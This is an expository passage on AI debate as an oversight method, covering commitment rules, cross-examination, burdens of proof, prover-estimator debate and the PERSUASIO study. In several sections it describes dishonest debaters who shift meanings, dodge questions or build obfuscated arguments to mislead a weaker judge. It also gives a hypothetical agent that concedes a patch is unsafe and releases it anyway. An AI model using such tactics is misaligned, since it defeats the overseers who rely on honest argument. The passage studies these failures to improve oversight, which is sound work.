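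Walton and Krabbe addressed this problem in 1995 by describing two kinds of persuasion dialogue, one permissive and one rigorous. The permissive kind allows retractions, but a debater who retracts a premise also loses any premises that worked only in combination with it and any reasons it gave for the retracted premise. If the proponent in the backup debate retracts "The backups are complete", it also loses "Nobody has changed a file since the last backup", because neither premise supports the conclusion alone. It also loses the entry about the log, which was a reason for the retracted premise. The proponent may keep its main claim but needs a new argument for it.

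Similarly, a debater who accepts all the premises of the other side's argument, including the unstated ones, must accept its conclusion. To avoid the conclusion, the debater has to give up at least one premise. If the other side has supported that premise with a further argument, the debater must also reject a premise of that argument, and so on. Eventually the debater may have to give up something that its own case depends on.

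A debater's obligations also depend on how they acquired the commitment. Someone who asserts a statement must defend it on request, while someone who concedes it only lets the other side use it. In the patch dialogue, the opponent conceded that all tests pass. The proponent can build on this but can't ask the opponent to prove it, and Krabbe regards such a request as a subtle form of the straw man fallacy. Other concessions are harder to take back. For example, if both sides have presumed that an almanac is reliable, a debater who begins to doubt it must say why.

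Other games have different penalties. Wells and Reed describe Walton's game CB+, in which a player may disown a statement that follows from its commitments but risks losing the points it has scored.

A rigorous dialogue allows no retractions except the one that ends it. Walton and Krabbe proposed embedding such dialogues in permissive ones. If a debater refuses to accept something that seems to follow from its position, the other debater can demand a rigorous dialogue about that point alone. If the debater who refused loses, it must accept the point, and can retract it later only by also retracting one of the concessions the winner used. The opponent in the backup debate could demand a rigorous dialogue on whether a job that skips open files can produce a complete backup.

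Walton and Krabbe also considered unstated commitments, which they called dark-side commitments. These can be inferred from a person's background or behaviour, and the person may not be aware of them. In Krabbe's example, Peter argues that the good skating weather will last because the almanac says so. When Olga questions this, he reminds her that she has always trusted the almanac completely, and she admits it. Under one version of the rules, Olga can't retract this admission for the rest of the dialogue.

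With a language model, one could look for unstated commitments in what the same model says elsewhere. Debate researchers tried something close to this.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

In late 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied oversight debate using people in place of AI systems, and they published their account in 2020. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time.

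Free-form debates didn't work reliably because the dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject by asking new ones. The team therefore had debaters split their arguments into smaller claims and decide the debate on a single disputed claim. But the dishonest debater could then wait to see which claim the honest debater attacked before deciding what that claim had meant.

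The team illustrated this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater attacks either count, the dishonest debater says that "between" includes 5, which makes that count correct. The total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim will be attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning will be convenient. In the example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can then attack the second count, because only 7 fits that definition. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater could have attacked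 the addition instead. If several copies disagreed, the honest debater could show the judge their answers.

In the backup debate, the opponent could ask a copy of the proponent taken just after P1 what "complete" means. At that point nobody has mentioned the log or the open files. The answer would be a commitment that the proponent held but hadn't stated, and the proponent couldn't take it back.

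Cross-examination also has theoretical support. Irving and colleagues had shown that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and would take a computer exponential time to check. A judge can't read such a solution, but if copies of the debater give consistent answers about any part of it, the debater is as firmly committed as if it had written out the whole solution in advance.

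Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to approximate the method. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the point the question was about and replayed the debate from there with that answer fixed. This depended on both debaters acting in good faith. The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is limited evidence that it would work on trained AI debaters.

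An inconsistency between copies also doesn't prove dishonesty. An honest debater and its copy might answer an obscure enough question differently because it was new to both. They might also give the same answer in different words, and someone would have to decide whether the difference mattered.

In a follow-up later in 2020, the team still used cross-examination to address ambiguity but reported a harder problem, obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Some newer systems use simpler ways to hold debaters to what they said. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to quote an opponent's exact claim before rebutting it, and Li and colleagues' agent searches the opponent's earlier statements. A quotation would show that the proponent wrote "complete" but not what the proponent meant by it.

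### Honest corrections and easy escapes

Strict rules can penalise a debater for being honest. Suppose the proponent in the backup debate forgot about this morning's edits when it made P1. If retracting the claim means losing, a debater rewarded for winning will look for a way to defend the mistake. It might argue, for instance, that editing a file doesn't really change it, and the judge would then have to deal with that bad argument instead of a correction.

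Loose rules, by contrast, let a debater make a strong claim, see whether the opponent notices anything wrong with it, and withdraw it without penalty if the opponent does. Walton and Krabbe's penalty doesn't entirely prevent this. When the proponent retracts "The backups are complete", its other premise in P1 is removed too, so the contradiction with the morning's edits disappears from the store. The proponent has lost an argument, but a judge who looked only at the current commitments would see a consistent debater.

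One way to reduce the problem is to keep a full history of the commitment store instead of only its latest state. The judge could then see when the proponent corrected itself and what the opponent had just said. This would help the judge distinguish a correction that the proponent volunteered from one that it made only after the opponent had found the error.

Theorists disagree about whether the other side gets any say in a retraction. Krabbe thinks that a debater doesn't have to justify retracting an assertion, since the debater is giving in. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state, which the other participants can reject. Being able to reject a retraction seems useful when a debater tries to take back something that helps its opponent. If the proponent retracted its statement about the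 morning's edits, the opponent could object that the statement was true and point to the evidence, which the retraction doesn't change.

Automatic penalties would also require reading each argument correctly. Krabbe's original rule assumed that all the premises offered for a conclusion depend on each other. After Chris Reed commented on it, Krabbe accepted that the rule shouldn't apply to independent reasons. A debater who gives two separate reasons and retracts one should be able to keep the other.

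### Commitment without belief

A medieval Respondent could answer well while upholding a falsehood, and Uckelman shows how an Opponent could exploit this. The Respondent agrees to uphold the false statement "You are in Rome". The Opponent then proposes "Either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop." The Respondent must grant this because it neither follows from the first statement nor conflicts with it, and it is true, since the Respondent is not in fact in Rome. But the two statements together imply that the Respondent is a bishop, which the Respondent must also grant. By the same method, the Opponent can start from one falsehood and make the Respondent grant any other statement that is consistent with it.

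Godden made a different objection in 2010. He argued that changing someone's commitments doesn't resolve a difference of opinion unless it also changes what the person believes. Kurek (2012), in *The role of belief in (legal) argumentation*, quotes him as saying that argument has failed if someone concedes a position and then acts "as if no such concession had been made". Kurek lists four situations from Godden's paper in which this could happen:

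- The rules of the discussion prevent a speaker from using relevant information or making a certain move.
- The speaker thinks the other side is wrong but isn't skilled enough to show it.
- The speaker thinks that contrary evidence exists but doesn't know enough to produce it.
- The argument didn't address the speaker's real reasons.

A debate between AI systems could produce any of these, especially if one system is much stronger than the other.

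*Belief, Rationality And The "Jurisdiction Of Argumentation"* (2010) agrees that someone who concedes a point should normally change their mind to match. But it treats this as a rule of belief or reasoning, not of argument, because people can concede things they don't believe without anyone knowing. Someone who evaluates an argument can check only the moves that the speakers made in public.

Kurek agrees with Godden about the goal of argument but sees a problem with this view too. It assumes that people can bring their beliefs into line with the outcome of an argument, and self-deception shows that they often don't. Focusing on belief wouldn't restore the connection to truth either, since two debaters can sincerely agree on something false.

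How much the objection matters depends on what the debate is for. In an oversight debate, the judge's opinion counts, and it makes little difference whether the losing debater was convinced. The debater's conviction matters more if the debaters are agents that will act afterwards. An agent that concedes that a patch is unsafe and releases it anyway has failed in the way Godden describes, but its actions can be checked against its concession. *A dialogue model of belief* proposes inferring what an agent believes from its commitments, including those that come from its actions and goals. The release would then count as evidence that the concession was insincere.

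### Asking debaters how they are doing

A possibly simpler method is to ask a debater privately what it thinks. Prasad and Nguyen did something similar with ten models current in early 2025. The models debated six policy motions in three rounds, and after each of its speeches, a model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. They ran 60 debates in each of four setups.

| Setup | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates with both sides above 75 at the end |
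|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Two copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the bets of well-calibrated opponents should average 50. The average rose during the debate in every setup. The in-or-out rule also allows only one side to be ahead at any point, and an argument that improves one side's position worsens the other's. So when both sides became more confident, at least one side's confidence was moving away from the actual state of the argument.

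The design explains some of the optimism, because each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. This was true in all three rounds, however, so it doesn't easily explain the increase. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, the average rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, so prompting had an effect. Newer models may also be better calibrated.

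The experiment can't show which models were wrong in a particular debate, because Prasad and Nguyen used AI judges that sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models also bet on whether they would win, not on whether the motion was true. A model that expected the judges to like its speech could bet 90 while defending a motion it would reject if asked directly.

The models' bets also didn't always match the reasons they gave for them. Among explanations that included a numerical estimate, 9.4% didn't match the bet in debates between different models, and 20.4% didn't match when the opponent could see the bets. An opponent can challenge a claim made in the debate but not a private answer.

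## Who has to prove what, and how much proof is enough?

A commitment store shows which claims a debater has to defend, but not how good the defence must be or who loses if the evidence is balanced. Suppose the patch debate ends with two coverage reports, one that lists a login test and one that doesn't, and the judge can't tell which is right. On the same arguments, the proponent loses if they had to show that the patch is safe, but wins if the opponent had to show that it is unsafe.

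Courts face this problem all the time, and much of the formal work on it comes from researchers in AI and law.

### Three burdens of proof

Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* distinguishes three burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer just enough evidence on a point that reasonable people could disagree about it. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision maker is still unconvinced at the end. The tactical burden is on whoever would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now.

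Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, give a question for identifying each burden, which the table paraphrases.

| Burden | Identifying question | What sets it | Can it shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Who loses on this point if nobody offers evidence? | The law | No, it ends once the party meets it |
| Persuasion | Who loses on this point if the evidence is balanced at the end? | The law | No |
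| Tactical | Who would probably lose on this point if this were the final stage? | The arguments so far | Yes, any number of times |

The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the prosecution can't anticipate every defence, so the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence. The prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. But in a civil dispute about a contract, a defendant who claims to have been insane when accepting the offer must both produce evidence of this and persuade the court, so the contract stands if the evidence is balanced.

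Prakken and Sartor show how the tactical burden moves in the murder trial. The prosecution proves an intentional killing, so the accused will probably be convicted unless the defence responds. The defence calls a witness who says the victim had a knife. Now the prosecution is likely to lose, so it calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away. The defence replies that this witness is a friend of the victim. The tactical burden changes sides after each step, but the prosecution has the burden of persuasion throughout.

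Having the tactical burden is much like being behind under the in-or-out rule, except that a party has to guess how the judge will compare conflicting arguments. The party with the burden of persuasion also has to defeat the other side's argument outright, while the other side only has to raise enough doubt. If the proponent in the patch debate has to persuade the judge that the patch is safe, the opponent can raise enough doubt with an equally credible coverage report.

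Legal writers disagree about whether the burden of production can shift. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, cite the legal scholar Wigmore for the view that it can. Prakken and Sartor think that people who say this are really describing the tactical burden. The distinction is useful for AI debates too, because a debater who has just heard a strong objection needs to respond to avoid losing, but the objector may still have more to prove.

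### Setting a burden and disputing it

Carneades, a computer model of argument by Gordon and colleagues, assigns burdens of proof to individual premises. Suppose a debater argues that a software patch is safe because a security engineer said so. The model would divide the premises of this argument into three types.

| Type of premise | In the argument from the engineer's opinion | Who has to produce evidence |
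|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The engineer is an expert in this field and did say that the patch is safe. | The debater who gave the argument |
| Assumption | The engineer is credible and based the opinion on evidence. | The debater who gave the argument, but only after the other side questions it |
| Exception | The engineer is unreliable, or other experts disagree. | The debater who objects |

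Gordon and colleagues make unreliability an exception because it is easier to give an example of someone being unreliable than to prove there are none. More generally, they put the burden of production on the party with better access to the evidence.

Exceptions also make it harder for a debater to win by endlessly asking "why". If the opponent only asks whether the engineer is reliable, the argument still stands. The opponent has to produce some evidence that the engineer is unreliable before the other side needs to respond.

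Debaters may disagree about which type a premise belongs to. Prakken, Reed and Walton argue in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (2005) that whether a burden has shifted can itself be disputed, and they extend a persuasion game to regulate such disputes. They point out that these disputes are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule. In the patch debate, one side might rely on the rule "a patch is safe if it passes its tests and the tests cover the changed code", and the other on "a patch is safe if it passes its tests, unless the tests miss some of the changed code". The rules sound almost identical, but under the first the proponent has to show that the tests cover the changed code, and under the second the opponent has to show that they miss some of it.

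A judge can settle such a dispute. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a neutral adjudicator to Prakken's earlier two-player framework. The parties argue in a pleadings phase, and the adjudicator then decides the case in a decision phase. During the pleadings, the adjudicator can make a special move that gives one party the burden of production for a disputed statement.

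Prakken illustrates this with an imaginary lawsuit over 500 euros. The plaintiff relies on a signed contract, and the defendant denies having signed it. When the plaintiff asks "Why?", the judge rules that anyone who relies on a disputed signature of this kind must prove it is genuine. The plaintiff then compares it with three signatures known to be the defendant's. Later, the defendant produces a court document to prove insanity. When the plaintiff disputes its authenticity, the judge puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, because the document looks official. The plaintiff offers a laboratory report showing that it is forged, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived too late.

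Each ruling cites a legal rule, so the parties can see why they have the burden of proof. In an AI debate, a judge could similarly stop a debater from demanding proof of something both sides can check. But the judge would need rules to apply, and a judge weaker than the debaters may not know which of them has better access to the evidence.

Another problem is that in the decision phase of Prakken's model, the adjudicator can put forward arguments that the parties have no chance to answer. The plaintiff's last argument is that he couldn't have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal. The judge rejects this because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, a point the defendant never made. If an AI judge did the same with a false belief about login tests, neither debater could correct it.

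### Proof standards

A proof standard says how strong the support for a claim must be before the claim is accepted. In Carneades, an argument is defensible if all its premises hold, and Gordon and colleagues define three standards in terms of defensible arguments:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one defensible argument for the claim.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for the claim has priority over every defensible argument against it.
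- **Dialectical validity:** there is a defensible argument for the claim and none against it.

Scintilla of evidence is so weak that a claim and its opposite can both meet it. This can't happen under the other two.

In later work, Gordon and Walton gave arguments weights between 0 and 1 and added proof standards modelled on legal ones. Suppose the proponent claims that the login path is tested. A newer coverage report supports the claim with a weight of 0.6, and an older one counts against it with a weight of 0.5. The thresholds below are only examples, since the designer of a debate would have to choose them.

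| Standard | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Some defensible argument for the claim | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest against it | Met, since 0.6 is more than 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The strongest argument for the claim weighs more than 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3 | Not met, since the lead is 0.1 |
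| Beyond reasonable doubt | As above, and the strongest argument against weighs less than 0.2 | Not met |
| Dialectical validity | No defensible argument against the claim | Not met |

The weights only describe how strong each argument is. They are not the probabilities that the claim is true or false, because they add up to 1.1. A judge who accepts the claim under the preponderance standard could still think it quite likely that the login path is untested.

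The choice of standard can also determine who benefits from a tie. Gordon and colleagues return to the murder case, with one witness who supports self-defence and another who contradicts it. If neither testimony is stronger, their criminal standard accepts self-defence, because it requires only that the argument against self-defence not be stronger. Their civil standard doesn't accept self-defence, because the argument for it would have to be stronger.

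Ties matter even on minor points. Suppose the proponent argues that the tests cover the changed code because the developer's notes say so. The opponent replies that the login path is untested, and two equally good coverage reports disagree on whether it is. Under the best-argument standard in Carneades, "the login path is untested" is not acceptable, so the objection fails and the proponent wins the point. In Prakken and Sartor's analysis, if the proponent has the burden of persuasion, the unresolved objection stops the proponent from winning.

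Gordon and colleagues defend their result by saying that the opponent had to prove the statement about the login path and failed. That seems reasonable if the opponent could easily have found better evidence. But in an oversight debate about safety, the same rule would let a patch through despite an objection that nobody had refuted. A designer can avoid this by setting a lower standard of proof for objections than for the claim that the patch is safe.

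### Which side should have the burden?

Economists have studied which rules lead a judge to make the fewest mistakes. Hyun Song Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) considers two parties with opposed interests who may or may not have evidence. They can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If neither produces anything decisive, the judge should rule against the party that was more likely to be informed, because its silence is more revealing.

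For example, suppose a judge initially thinks a patch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the model that wrote it can prove this 90% of the time. If it is unsafe, the critic can prove that 30% of the time. Neither side will have proof for 10% of safe patches and 70% of unsafe ones. If neither side offers proof, the probability that the patch is unsafe is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, and the model that wrote it should lose.

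In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein consider a listener who has time to hear only some of the evidence. In their example, five independent considerations each favour one of two sides, and the right decision is the one most of them favour. The debaters know all five but can't misrepresent them. Under the best rules, the debaters speak in turn, and whether a counterargument succeeds depends on which argument it answers. So the first speaker's choice of argument affects what the other side has to show, even though the considerations are independent.

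Shin's result suggests that a model defending its own work should usually bear the burden of proof, since it tends to know more about the work than a critic. If the critic is a copy of the same model with access to the same files, this difference in knowledge may be small. Both results assume that debaters can't invent evidence. Language models can easily do so, so the results apply best where the judge can check quotations, files or test results directly.

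### When nobody can find the flaw

Who has the burden of proof matters most when an argument contains an error that neither side can locate. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and colleagues encountered in experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors, but finding the factors could take impossibly long. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen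 range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater guesses again. If only one range contains a factor at each step, the honest debater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly five times in a row.

Buhl and colleagues explain that in classic debate protocols, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the other side's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. If the critic could instead win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, it could do so against any long argument, including a correct one. An honest debater might be unable to prove every step to a judge with limited time.

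An earlier protocol, called doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. The debater would lose one of the main advantages of debate, that the two sides need to examine only a small part of a long argument.

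### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol lets the critic express doubt without having to locate the error. One debater, the prover, is called Alice. The other, the estimator, is called Bob. A debate has these steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial reward that is more likely the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
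2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their truth is related. For instance, he can say that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
4. The protocol uses Bob's new estimates to work out how likely the original claim is, and compares the result with his earlier estimate. If Alice correctly predicted the direction of any difference, she gains and Bob loses by the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses and he gains.
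5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check. This judgement replaces Bob's new estimates in the comparison.

Suppose Alice correctly says that a patch is safe and Bob dishonestly gives this a probability of 0.2. Alice says that his estimate is too low and divides her claim into two subclaims, both of which have to be true. If Bob gives each a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent, his new estimates imply 0.81 for the original claim, and Alice gains in proportion to the difference of 0.61. Bob could avoid this by giving one subclaim a probability of 0.2 and the other a probability of 1. But Alice can then choose the subclaim at 0.2 and continue until Bob either contradicts himself or faces the human judge.

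If Alice says that the large number is prime, Bob can say that it almost certainly isn't. He then says that exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor, and gives each range a 10% chance of being that one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. When she chooses a range, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice can't find a substantial mistake in Bob's estimates, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

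Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining much by giving wrong answers. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice can still win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

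### The stability assumption

An honest Alice is guaranteed to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The definition uses a number ρ and requires that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are related.

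For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and we accept the majority view. About 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong to change the result. If those 10 are picked at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is about 4. Now suppose a mathematical proof needs all of its 100 steps. If exactly one unknown step is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

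In an earlier version of the work, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using how likely each subclaim is to be wrong overall, instead of how likely it is to be wrong given the others.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when her answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this necessary, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Buhl and colleagues describe this as the protocol giving no answer, which is safe but not useful if it happens often. One possible remedy is to have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

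Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocol in terms of incentives and computing power, so treating it as a rule about the burden of proof is an interpretation. On this reading, Alice has the burden of persuasion, because Bob wins if neither player can locate a flaw. Bob has the smaller burden of giving estimates that stay consistent and agree with the human judge at the end. He couldn't meet it by doubting everything, because if he gave a low probability to each of several true subclaims, Alice could choose one and gain from his mistake.

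### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but she must now say whether each one is true or false. Her answers must support the original claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as following the majority of published papers.

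Bob then checks how sensitive her argument is to errors. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that subclaim. At the end, a human checks one small claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

Li and colleagues give an example in which Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If the majority doesn't really support it, at least a quarter of the papers she counted must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can instead object that the argument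 is too sensitive to a single error, in which case Alice loses.

The chance of catching a wrong answer falls with each additional round. If the limit is 4 and there are five rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it in one debate. Running the debate about 4,700 times would raise this to 99%. By comparison, checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each step would require about 9.5 billion checks.

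Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such an argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements. The result doesn't help if the agreed rule is bad or the human judges wrongly.

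We can again interpret this protocol as an allocation of burdens, although Li and colleagues don't present it that way. Alice has to give an argument that would survive a few errors, and Bob can defeat a fragile one without showing that it contains an error. This resembles a proof standard, but it concerns the argument's structure, not the strength of the evidence. Alice can also lose when she is right, for example if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption and she can't find a more robust argument.

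### Counting burdens in a transcript

To measure how debaters handle burdens of proof, a reader would first have to record who had to prove each disputed claim and to what standard. The reader could then classify the replies to each challenge. For example, the opponent might challenge the proponent's claim that the tests cover the changed code by asking why we should think they cover the login path.

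| The proponent's reply | Classification |
|---|---|
| "The coverage report lists a login test." | Challenge answered |
| "I withdraw the claim that the tests cover the changed code." | Challenge answered by a retraction |
| "The patch also fixes two older bugs." | Burden evaded |
| "Can you show that they don't?" | Burden shifted without a reason |
| "The release system blocks any patch with untested code, so you would have to show that it failed here." | Burden shifted with a reason |

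Answering a challenge only meets the burden of production, and the judge still has to decide whether the answer meets the proof standard. Challenges made in the last turn shouldn't count, because the other side had no chance to respond.

The classification depends on who had the burden of proof at the start. If the debaters had agreed that patches which pass their tests are safe unless someone shows a gap in the tests, "Can you show that they don't?" would be a good reply. One could measure how much a verdict depends on such a choice by giving an AI judge the same transcript several times, changing only which side has the burden or what standard of proof applies. If the verdict changes, the debaters' arguments alone didn't determine it.

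Counting replies would not expose an obfuscated argument. The debater who says that the large number is prime would get a perfect score for answering every challenge with a more detailed list of ranges and never evading a burden of proof. A reader should therefore also record how many subclaims must be wrong for the conclusion to fail. The argument about primes fails if a single range is wrong.

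## What happened when debates with language models were scored by a formal game?

Checking every reply and concession by hand is slow, so some researchers have had software apply the rules during the debate. The fullest attempt so far seems to be PERSUASIO, a platform that Robinson and colleagues built from Prakken's account of persuasion dialogue. They ran 192 debates on it, ranked the debaters by who won under the rules, and compared that ranking with one by ordinary readers.

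### How PERSUASIO runs a debate

The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model debated in three setups, making nine versions in all. In the basic setup, a single prompt explained the game and the model wrote its reply. The second setup split the work across several prompts. The model wrote three candidate sentences for each type of reply the rules allowed, then picked the most persuasive in a separate prompt. The third setup added a database of political arguments.

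Two models faced each other in 144 debates, a student faced a model in 36, and two students faced each other in 12. Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and each debater had to argue from the left or the right. The first speaker opened with a one-sentence claim, the second opposed it, and they then took turns of up to five sentences.

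After each turn, a language model labelled every sentence as one of six moves and updated the speaker's commitment store. A speaker lost by conceding the other side's opening claim or retracting their own. Further prompts checked for both, and for new claims that repeated one already in the store. If nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a student, the result was a draw.

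PERSUASIO therefore uses the traditional ending rule and doesn't work out which arguments are in or out. After O7 in the patch dialogue, the proponent could get a draw just by repeating, until turn 40, that the patch is safe.

### How well software recognises moves

Robinson and colleagues report F1 scores for their 60-sentence labelling test. An F1 score falls when a model uses a label wrongly or misses a case where it applies, and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over the six types, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. They labelled about two thirds of the sentences correctly.

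Many of the errors came from confusing "why" moves, which demand grounds, with neutral questions. When the test left out the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. The labelling instructions may have contributed. Under one instruction, a demand for justification is a "why" move, but under the next, a sentence containing the word "why" is a "why" move and any other interrogative is a question. "What shows that the login path is untested?" demands grounds without using the word "why", so it is a "why" move under the first instruction and a question under the second.

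This mistake doesn't change who wins on PERSUASIO, but it would make any count of how debaters handled the burden of proof unreliable. Mistakes about concessions and retractions can change the winner. The published scores combine all the types, so they don't show how often the software identified these two correctly, and there is no similar test of the prompts that update the commitment stores. The labels also don't record which earlier move a sentence answers, although the in-or-out rule requires that information.

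Models have done better on some related tasks. In *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026), GPT-4o labelled what people were doing as they solved problems together in conversation. Its agreement with human coders was 0.69 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human coders agreed with each other at 0.72 to 0.85.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) found lower agreement in conversations about donating to charity. A model labelled each turn with one of 41 strategies. The researchers then merged these into three broad groups and compared the merged labels with existing human labels, which gave a kappa of 0.507. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detailed labels accepted 84, but this check was more lenient because the expert saw the model's label before judging it.

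### Two rankings of the same debaters

For the readers' ranking, 3,234 people made three comparisons each, 9,702 in total. Each time, they read four turns from each of two debates and said which of two speakers with the same political position was more persuasive. Robinson and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the strength of all 22 debaters, once from the readers' choices and once from the formal results.

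Readers put the nine model versions in the first nine places. Under the formal scoring, a student whom readers had placed 15th came first. The readers' two favourites, GPT-4o and Grok 3 with the database, fell to 13th and 14th. The student whom readers had placed last came tenth.

The rankings agreed at 0.410 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models dominate when readers judge but fall sharply under formal scoring, and that humans show the opposite pattern.

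The paper's results only partly support this. The formal top ten includes six humans according to the paper's text, but five according to its published ranking. Humans took all eight of the lowest places, so every model finished in the top 14. In the formal ranking, the models placed 8th on average and the students 14th.

The two published rankings of the 22 debaters disagree on the order of 88 of the 231 possible pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half.

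| Pairs | Number of pairs | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a student | 117 | 27 (23%) |
| Two students | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two models | 36 | 22 (61%) |
| All | 231 | 88 (38%) |

The readers' ranking and the formal ranking both usually put models above students, and this accounts for all of the agreement between them. Among the students, readers' preferences did not predict who did well formally. Among the models, the two rankings disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. The gap between sounding persuasive and winning formally is therefore clearest within each group. The study gives much less support to the idea that people argue better than models and only sound worse.

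Even this is uncertain, because the students debated fewer than five times each on average (by the published totals, 13 students filled 60 places). A single concession could therefore move a student far up or down the ranking. Mistral Medium in its basic setup came second without facing a human. Robinson and colleagues call the study exploratory and did no significance tests. They also don't say how many debates ended in a draw, which counted as half a win for each side. If most did, a few concessions determined the formal ranking.

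The two rankings were also based on different evidence. Readers saw four turns, which might not include the concession that ended the debate. They often disagreed about individual comparisons (alpha was 0.188), although the combined ranking was much the same across most groups of readers. The debates covered only one topic, and companies have since replaced the models.

### Losing an argument or giving in

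Robinson and colleagues call the formal ranking "logical persuasiveness". But a debater could rank high on it either by arguing well or by never giving in.

The risk is greater because each model judged for itself whether it had made a concession or retraction that should end the debate. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people also have to recognise when someone has undermined their position. They warn that some models may be more willing to concede than others, and that a neutral judge might have produced different results.

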